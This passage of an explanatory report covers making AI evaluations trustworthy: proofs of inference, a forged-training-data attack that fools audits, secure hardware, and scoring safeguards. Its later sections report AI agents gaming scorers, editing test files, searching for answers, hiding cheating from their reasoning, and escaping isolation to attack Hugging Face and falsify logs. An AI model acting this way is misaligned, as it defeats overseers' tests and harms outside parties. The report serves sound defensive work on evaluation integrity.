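4. A customer who later doubts an answer can ask the company to prove that the model with the same hash gives that answer to that question.

The simplest way to combine the proofs is to publish them together. Outsiders can then calculate other measures, such as the model's accuracy on women's faces compared with men's. However, they also see every answer, and a rival could train a copy of the model on those answers. The company can hide the answers by using one further proof that reveals only the score, but this takes more computing, and somebody has to check the scoring code.

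The last step doesn't slow the service down, because the company can answer immediately and prove the answer later. But a successful proof shows only that the company can get the answer from the certified model. It may have used a different model when the customer first asked. If customers challenge enough varied answers, a company that regularly serves another model is likely to fail a challenge eventually.

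In 2024 the method was far too slow for commercial language models. Each proof took 3.1 seconds for a small image network with 19,800 weights, so proofs for all 10,000 MNIST test images would take almost nine hours. For a miniature language model with 250,000 weights, each token took 2,781 seconds to prove, and the method needed a 219-gigabyte key. At that speed, proofs for 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 16 days on one machine. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

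Such proofs now take far less computation than they did then. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system and compares it with FlashProve.

| System | Largest language model shown | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
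|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 803 seconds per run | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so their times are only roughly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens, which suits multiple-choice questions. Proofs for 10,000 questions of that length would take about 26 hours on one high-end processor. A Sable proof covers a whole reply and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or $640 for 10,000 replies of that length. But Sable leaves out the masking, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights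 would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

An organiser could afford these sums for an important test, but few companies would pay them for every customer's question. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model normally.

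Converting the model to whole numbers also changes it. The whole-number version of Sable's 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The conversion changed two other models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K by less than two points, but even a loss that small could lower a model's rank by several places on a crowded leaderboard. A more basic difficulty, according to Song, is that an honest company may be unable to prove an answer it has already given, because its ordinary software rounded a number differently.

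Checking only a random part of the calculation takes much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares such a method with zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights. zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof, while the sampling method committed to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds. However, the sampling method's proofs include the weights used in the sampled steps, so a company that keeps its weights secret could not share the proofs freely.

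Song's own system also samples, but it hides the weights and works with a company's ordinary software. Under the system's default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in a reply and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch companies that save money by running cheaper models. The limit is too loose for scoring a test, because a company can turn a wrong answer into a right one by changing a single token after a page of reasoning.

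### Forging the training data

Even a perfect proof shows only how a model did on one set of questions. South and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, prove its score honestly and then serve that same model. Every check would pass. In July 2026, Carter Luck and five other researchers showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* how misleading the result can be.

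They imagine an insurer that wants to deny as many claims as possible, while an auditor demands 95% accuracy. The auditor either uses a public dataset or sends the data to the insurer before the insurer commits to a model. A lookup table would pass an audit of accuracy alone. Some schemes therefore also require proof that the company trained the model with an agreed method on data it has committed to. The researchers got past this too, by following the training method exactly and forging the data:

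1. The insurer puts every audit example into its training set, with the correct answer.
2. It takes each audit example and makes two near-copies for every feature, such as age or the size of the claim. One has a slightly higher value and the other a slightly lower one. It labels all of them "deny".
3. It trains an ordinary decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of questions such as "Is the claim above $5,000?", and lets the tree grow until every group contains only one answer.

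With 1,000 audit examples and ten features, this adds 20,000 near-copies, which tightly surround the approved audit examples. The researchers proved that the resulting tree gets every audit example right and denies every claim that isn't almost identical to an approved one.

They tested the idea on six public datasets often used in fairness research, covering subjects such as employment, credit and crime. From each, they kept 30% of the cases as fresh data, used 1,000 as the audit set (500 for the smaller German Credit dataset) and trained on the rest. In this version, near-copies got the opposite of the correct answer instead of an automatic "deny". At full strength, the attack also reversed the label of every ordinary training example. In the most extreme case, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data. Random guesses on a yes-or-no question would score 50%,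 so the model had effectively learned to give wrong answers.

The insurer's version of the attack is more realistic. On the employment data, the strongest attack denied nearly everyone outside the audit set, while the denial rate inside the set looked normal. True accuracy fell only to about 60%, because "deny" was correct in roughly that share of cases. A similar attack hid discrimination by keeping approval rates for men and women almost equal on the audit data, while they differed by nearly 100 percentage points on fresh data.

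According to the paper, the attack can work when the company knows only a small part of the audit data, but the less of the data it knows, the less damage the attack can do. If a company knew half of the examples and needed a score of 95%, its model would still have to get 90% of the other half right.

The researchers tried two standard statistical tests that an auditor might use to spot problems in the training data, and neither caught the attack. They applied the tests one feature at a time. Welch's t-test checks whether two samples have the same average, and Levene's test checks whether they are equally spread out. The attacker can add more copies of the audit examples until the training data have nearly the same averages as the audit data. For age, among people with one of the two labels, the t-test gave 0.65 for honest data and 0.003 for forged data, where zero is a perfect match, so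 the forged data looked better than the honest data.

The researchers note that such a close match could itself arouse suspicion. However, an attacker could weaken the attack to avoid this. Neither test looks for duplicates, which seems the more obvious check. An auditor could demand a proof that no audit example appears in the training data. This would catch exact copies, but probably not slightly altered ones.

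The proof that the attack always works covers only decision trees. For neural networks, the evidence is preliminary and the effect is smaller. On the employment data, networks averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on held-out data, a 19-point gap that would still make an audit useless.

The researchers also examined nine published schemes for proving accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable only if the auditor uses a public dataset, which their papers suggest doing. The researchers chose the nine as illustrations, so we can't use the result to estimate how common the problem is, but it does show that good cryptographers can overlook it. One of the researchers, Nicolas Papernot, had co-written two of the vulnerable schemes.

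Kang and colleagues had avoided the attack in 2022 by making the company commit to its model before seeing the test set. The customer also commits to the test set, and both deposit money. The customer then reveals the test set, and the company loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. The other two resistant schemes check decisions about real customers after the model is in use.

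### Commit, sample, prove

The researchers propose a general remedy with the same order of events:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n fresh test examples at random and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves, without revealing the model, that the committed model's error on those examples is low enough.

Forged training data can't help a company that doesn't yet know the test examples. Because the commitment fixes the model before the examples are drawn, testing it on them is again like flipping a coin with a fixed bias. The auditor therefore doesn't need to see the training data or trust the company's account of it.

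The test examples must be newly chosen, and the company must not have seen them before, because a model that had memorised a public benchmark would pass any test drawn from it.

The auditor also has to allow for luck. Suppose the highest acceptable error is t, and the auditor passes any model whose measured error is at most t + d. By Hoeffding's bound:

Pr( a model with true error of at most t fails ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nd²)

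Pr( a model with true error above t + 2d passes ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nd²)

A good model fails only if its measured error is more than d above its true error, and a bad one passes only if its measured error is at least d below its true error. With n = 10,000 and d = 0.02, each of these deviations has a probability of at most 0.0007. Models with a true error between t and t + 2d may pass or fail. If the auditor sets t at 5%, a model passes when its measured error is at most 7%, and the auditor can be confident that its true error is at most 9%.

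The table keeps the same probabilities and shows how the guarantee depends on the size of the test:

| Test examples (n) | Margin (d) | Highest measured error that passes, for t = 5% | Highest true error the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 7% | 9% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 6% | 7% |

The experiments' audit sets of 1,000 examples would therefore give only a weak guarantee, even with the right order of events. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples and roughly four times as much computation for the proofs.

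The auditor must also limit the number of attempts. If a company submitted 100 bad models, each against a fresh test, the chance of at least one passing could be up to 7%. If the company abandons an audit after seeing the questions, that should count as a failure, because otherwise it could continue only when it expected to do well.

The remedy also works for fairness, with a wider margin because the auditor compares two groups. It doesn't help with proofs that a company has trained a model privately, which means adding noise during training to hide each person's influence. A company can defeat that protection by including one person's record many times, and it can do this without knowing any audit data.

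### Why the auditor needs new data each time

In the second step, the company receives the test examples, which it needs to run the model and make the proof. Afterwards, it can train its next model on them or forge new training data around them, so the test is effectively a public dataset for that company and any other that gets a copy. An auditor who wants to compare several companies on one test therefore has to collect all their commitments before sending the examples to anyone.

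The researchers suggest three ways to deal with this. First, the auditor can collect new data for every audit, which is simple but expensive. Second, the two sides can use secure multi-party computation, a set of methods for calculating a result together without showing each other their data. This would keep the questions secret, although repeated scores would still reveal a little about them. But a version cited by Kang and colleagues, which is safe against cheating parties, needed up to 550 gigabytes of communication for a single example on a toy dataset. Third, the auditor can check the model continuously on real customers' questions, but then the auditor gets evidence only after people have started relying on the model.

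### Trusting a chip maker or the company

Secure hardware, which the Golden Grain marketplace relies on, is an alternative that takes much less computation. The processor runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read, then signs a statement of which program it ran. The organiser and the company would agree on an evaluation program. The company would load its encrypted weights, the organiser would send encrypted questions, and only the score would come out. The company would never see the questions, so the organiser could reuse them, within the limits that repeated scoring imposes.

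Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on such tools, which process encrypted data and show that only servers proven trustworthy can read it. The company gives the security of its model's weights as one of the two main reasons to use these tools. According to figures Song cites, the protection slows an Nvidia H100 processor by 2.9% when it handles 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handles one.

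The organiser has to trust the chip maker instead of the company. Someone who steals the maker's signing keys or finds a flaw in the chip's built-in software could forge a statement. Attackers can also sometimes work out secrets from a chip's timing or power use, and the company being tested may have the chip in its own building. Song adds that this approach doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

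Most tests of closed endpoints currently rely only on the company's promise that a named version will stay the same. The company could sign each answer, but the signature would prove only that the company claimed the answer came from that version. Organisers can compare an endpoint's answers with reference samples from the real model, but according to the research Song cites, these comparisons fail when the company sends 20% or less of its traffic to a different model. A company that sent a fifth of the test questions to a system 20 points more accurate would gain four points and could go unnoticed.

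Fingerprints of a model's internal calculations are far more sensitive. One method detects almost perfectly when a company has compressed its model's weights to 4 bits each. But the checker needs the real weights, the full prompt and any random seed, so only an auditor with confidential access to the model could use this method.

| Method | Whom or what the organiser has to trust |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that checks the proofs |
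| Secure hardware | The chip maker's keys, its built-in software and the chip's physical security |
| Version promise | The company |

An organiser can make a version promise much stronger with a small number of proofs. The company would commit to its model before the test and submit all its answers through the endpoint. The organiser would then pick 100 answers at random and ask for proof that the committed model produces each one. To gain four points by using another system, a company would have to change at least 4% of the answers, and 100 random checks would have a 98% chance of catching at least one changed answer. For one-token answers, FlashProve could produce the 100 proofs in about a quarter of an hour on one processor. The company would have to take the test with the whole-number version of its model that FlashProve uses. That version chose a different token from the ordinary one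 at 7 to 9% of positions, so an honest company that took the test with the ordinary version could fail the check.

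## Keeping answers and scoring out of the entrants' reach

Even if a company proves that a committed model produced every answer in a test, the score is worthless if the model could read the answer key during the run. The score will also be wrong if the key contains mistakes or the scoring program accepts something other than a real solution. Scoring therefore needs its own safeguards, because the answer key, the metric and the code that compares the key with a model's output can each leak or be faulty.

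The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a leak in its own tests on Cybench, a set of security puzzles from past hacking contests in which the solver has to find a secret string called a flag. Someone had accidentally left a flag in a configuration file that the models could open, and models had found it.

### Running the model and marking its answers separately

An organiser can avoid this kind of leak by treating the run and the marking as separate jobs:

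1. Before any model runs, the organiser publishes the metric, the time limits, the rule for retries and the method of combining results.
2. The model runs in an environment that contains the questions but no answers or scoring code, and has no connection to a place that does.
3. The harness saves the model's outputs and closes the environment.
4. A separate program, on a machine the model could never reach, compares the outputs with the answers.
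5. The organiser keeps the outputs and a log of the run where the model cannot alter them. Cruz and Aji would have the log record the model's version and settings, the running time, any failures and every use of a tool.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how step 4 helps. CAISI found that several models had edited the test files meant to check their work. The edits had no effect, because the scoring system restores the original files before marking.

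Separation cannot fix a scorer that checks the wrong thing. In CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a particular known flaw in a server's software, but the scorer checks for an effect such as the server becoming unresponsive. Some models overloaded the server instead. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 4.8% of the runs on CAISI's internal version succeeded by crashing the server this way.

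Organisers need to take extra care when an answer is a program, because the scorer has to run it. In the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, for example, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. An organiser should run such a function in a closed environment and compare the result with the key outside it, because otherwise the function could read the key.

The retry rule can matter as much as security. If a model is right 60% of the time and the harness gives it a second, independent try after every wrong answer, it will score 1 − 0.4² = 84%. A retry after a network failure gives no such advantage, because the failure has nothing to do with whether the answer was right. Cruz and Aji suggest allowing one retry for such temporary faults and none otherwise. They also want organisers to decide beforehand how to score a model that runs out of time.

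The method of combining results can decide the winner. Suppose a contest has one task with 500 questions and another with 100:

| Model | 500-question task | 100-question task | Share of all 600 questions | Average of the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 72% | 75% |

Model A wins if every question counts equally, but model B wins if every task counts equally. Both methods are defensible, but an organiser who chooses between them after seeing the scores is also deciding which model wins.

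### When the scorer turns out to be wrong

FrontierMath consists of difficult, mostly secret problems that the research group Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. In the original release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty (Epoch AI, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). But in June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

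An organiser who finds an error in the answer key has to rescore every submission, because entrants report the errors that lowered their own scores. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and one team points out 20 that its model answered correctly. If the organiser corrects only that team's score, the team gains two percentage points while rivals who gave the same correct answers gain nothing. Other models may have matched the key's wrong answers, and their teams have no reason to report points they didn't earn.

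If the fault was in the answer key or the scoring code, the organiser can rescore the saved outputs, which is a good reason to keep them. If the fault changed what the models received, such as the prompt or the time limit, every model has to run again. The new result should replace the old one even when it is lower, because otherwise a team could keep the better of two runs and gain from luck. Cruz and Aji would rerun every entry after a correction, and they also propose a simple appeals process for disputes about scoring.

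A full rerun may be impossible if a company has withdrawn one of the models. The organiser should then keep the old and corrected results apart. Epoch AI gave the original version a separate page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and tested a selection of notable models on the new version. Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. The stable rankings were partly luck, since correcting GSM8K separated two models that had looked equally accurate.

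### Who should hold what

A person who writes the questions, runs the models and reports the results has many chances to favour an entrant, and outsiders have little chance of noticing. Cruz and Aji propose dividing the work on their sealed exam among four groups so that no group controls all of it. The last column of the table below gives an example of what could go wrong if a group took on another role.

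| Group | Job | Risk if it also took on another role |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Sets the rules and the plan for releasing material | If it saw early scores, it could pick a metric that favours one model |
| Task committee | Chooses, edits and seals the tasks | If it entered a model, it could train the model on the answers |
| Operators | Run every model through the harness | If they marked the answers too, they could rerun a favoured model until it did well |
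| Report team | Analyses and publishes the results | If it had written the tasks, it might play down their faults |

Task authors, who could not enter the same round, would also stay out of running and reporting the evaluation where possible. A small workshop may not have enough people for all of this, but it should at least make sure that no entrant can see the answers.

The scheme leaves out whoever pays for the test, who may also be an entrant. OpenAI commissioned 300 of FrontierMath's problems, and its o3 model set a record on the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems and has their statements and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anybody else.

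Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this arrangement. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. It has since admitted that it should have been more open.

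In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. A commenter replied, "Get that agreement in writing." Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had. A ban only on training would also still let a company use scores on the problems to choose between versions of a model.

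As a remedy, Epoch planned to hold out 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This stops a model from memorising the official solutions, but a company could still pay people to solve the problems. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so 50 would take perhaps a few hundred hours of work, which a large company could easily afford.

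The holdout set is also small. If a model's true accuracy is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between that score and its score on 250 other problems has a standard error of nearly 7. A ten-point advantage from having seen the solutions to those 250 could therefore be mistaken for chance. The holdout was an improvement, but it could reveal only heavy use of the solutions.

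Epoch also promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and access in future. Disclosure helps readers judge a score, but the entrant still has the answers. A funder that wants a credible result can pay for the test and receive only the scores until the organiser retires the questions.

### What a developer learns from a test of its endpoint

Even an organiser with no ties to the entrants has to send its questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but it could have experts or a stronger model answer the questions and train its next model on their answers. ARC Prize keeps a separate "semi-private" set of puzzles for this reason.

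Organisers usually rely on contracts. A developer may promise not to log the questions, or to delete them after the test and never use them in training. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that such measures have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential at Google. A contract gives the organiser a legal remedy, but the organiser can't inspect the company's servers for copies.

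Rotating the questions limits the damage if the promise is broken. An organiser with 3,000 questions who uses 500 in each round and then retires them can run six rounds before writing more. The organiser can also hold back a random half of the questions to look for leaks. With a pool of 1,000, it would send 500 to the endpoint in one round and all 1,000 in the next. A higher score on the first 500 would suggest that the developer had used those questions. At 80% accuracy, the difference between the two halves' scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the check would usually miss an advantage of two or three points.

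Secure hardware can avoid the disclosure altogether. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model in which Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model's weights. The questions came from unpublished sets held by Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. *TRUCE* described a working system of this kind in 2024 and reported that secure hardware added negligible overhead.

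The pilot shows that a large company can accept such a test for a model it sells. But the protected environment was a Google Cloud product, so the testers still depended partly on technology from the company they were testing. Using an independent cloud provider would make the arrangement more convincing.

### Models that search for the answers

People can see the questions or answers before a test or between tests, and an AI agent can also look for them during the test. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, for example to run code or search the web. NIST points out that the ability to run code gives agents many new ways to find unintended solutions. Freezing the model does not prevent this, because a frozen agent can still look up an answer that its developers never saw.

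Hamin and Edelman divide the problem into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task, as when models overloaded the CVE-Bench server.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how often this happens. They gave each of 22 models from seven developers 23 Cybench puzzles and let the models search the web. They ran every puzzle under three sets of instructions. One did not mention cheating, another told the models to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the strictest listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A language model read the log of each run, a program searched the logs for suspicious actions, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

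When given no instructions about cheating, the models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Only one of the 22 models never cheated, and it solved nothing. Under the strictest instructions, the share fell to 11 of 185 passes (5.9%), but eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating. Web searches for solutions became much rarer, but attempts to find answers in the test environment did not.

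Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less. Hamin and Edelman reported a lower bound of 0.3%, and Kouremetis and colleagues cite 3.4% from an audit by Adam Stein, Davis Brown and colleagues.

| Audit of Cybench | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Successes that came from finding a solution online | All runs | At least 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | Successes that came from a published solution or overwritten tests | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
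| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | Successes with any sign of cheating | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, strictest instructions | Successes with any sign of cheating | 185 successful runs | 5.9% |

Part of the difference comes from the denominator. The 78 passes are 15% of all 506 runs without an instruction, and this is the percentage to compare with 0.3%. The definition of cheating also differs. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if the agent was clearly looking for a solution, even if it didn't find one. CAISI examined older logs, in which only two models, o3 and GPT-5, had successfully used online solutions. The newer models were probably better at searching, and their harness gave them search tools.

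"Cheating" is also a harsh word for the runs in which nobody had told the models not to look up solutions. For those runs, 37.1% is the share of passes that are poor evidence of skill, and it is a weak measure of how often models break rules.

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting a "solve rate" that counts only clean passes. By that measure, GPT-5.4's score without an instruction was inflated fivefold, since only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. But a model that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the puzzle without it. When told to solve the puzzles legitimately, GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 to 20. The average clean rate across all the models rose from 26% to 36%. Without an instruction, the overall pass rate was 41.5%. Looking up answers therefore probably added around six points or less to the average score, rather than the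 15 implied by the solve rate. These figures are rough, because each model attempted each puzzle only once per set of instructions. But they suggest that organisers should block shortcuts before the test, because discarding suspicious passes afterwards can make a capable model look weak.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model that judged the logs for the audit, was also one of the 22 entrants, and it had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. The other checks and the high rates for several other Anthropic models make serious favouritism unlikely, but using a judge from outside the contest would have removed the doubt.

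All five models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed also tried to cheat in its security tests, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, when asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and that they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. An organiser needs a record of what an agent did because the agent's own account is unreliable.

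Someone also has to read that record. NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 0.3% of runs involve cheating, a reviewer who reads 100 logs at random has a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. Automated tools can search all the logs and pass suspicious ones to a person.

A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a security benchmark called ExploitGym. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

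Faults in the test contributed. Many of the agents were mistakenly given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The scorer would therefore have accepted an answer obtained by cheating. The agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the logs METR examined, which is why step 5 puts the logs out of the model's reach. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the huge volume of material and warns that such agents are often unreliable, so the exact numbers are less certain than the general picture.

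The incident suggests that hiding the answers isn't enough to make a test safe, because an agent may also attack the scorer, the logs or an outside company that might hold useful information. Organisers who test capable agents therefore need strict limits on network access and on communication between runs, and they should check that each task has a legitimate solution. Telling agents not to cheat takes almost no effort and clearly helps, but it can't replace those controls.

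### Letting outsiders check a secret test

Hiding the questions, answers and scoring code from entrants also hides them from everyone else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that private evaluations have their own risks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the questions are fair, whether the answers are correct or whether the organiser has favoured a client.

FrontierMath supports this objection. Only 12 of its 338 problems are public, and errors affected six times as many problems as Epoch had first estimated. A fairly small outside review might have revealed this sooner. A random sample of 30 problems would contain about two faulty ones at a 7% error rate and about 13 at 42%. Recognising errors is hard at this level, but reviewers could have missed half of them and still seen that 7% was too low.

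Cruz and Aji answer that secrecy should end once the organiser has scored the models. The organiser would then publish the tasks, the code and a record of each submission's version, settings and failures, with the reason for any exclusion. Hashes published before the contest would show that the released files are the ones the organiser used. Cruz and Aji would count their pilot as auditable only if at least one independent group could reproduce some of the results from the published material.

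This works well for an annual contest, but it has drawbacks. Outsiders find mistakes only after the ranking is published, and the organiser needs a new test for the next round. For closed endpoints, Cruz and Aji expect to release only summary logs in some cases, so outsiders could check the questions and the answer key but not every response. Releasing security tasks may also help attackers, so Cruz and Aji suggest delaying their release or leaving out the dangerous parts.

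An organiser who can't afford to write a new test every time can combine two partial measures. Outside reviewers with no stake in any entrant can inspect a random sample of questions and answers before the test, under a confidentiality agreement. The organiser can then publish each batch of questions when it is retired. Either measure would need OpenAI's permission for the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owns, so an organiser should settle the right to an outside review before accepting a funder's money.
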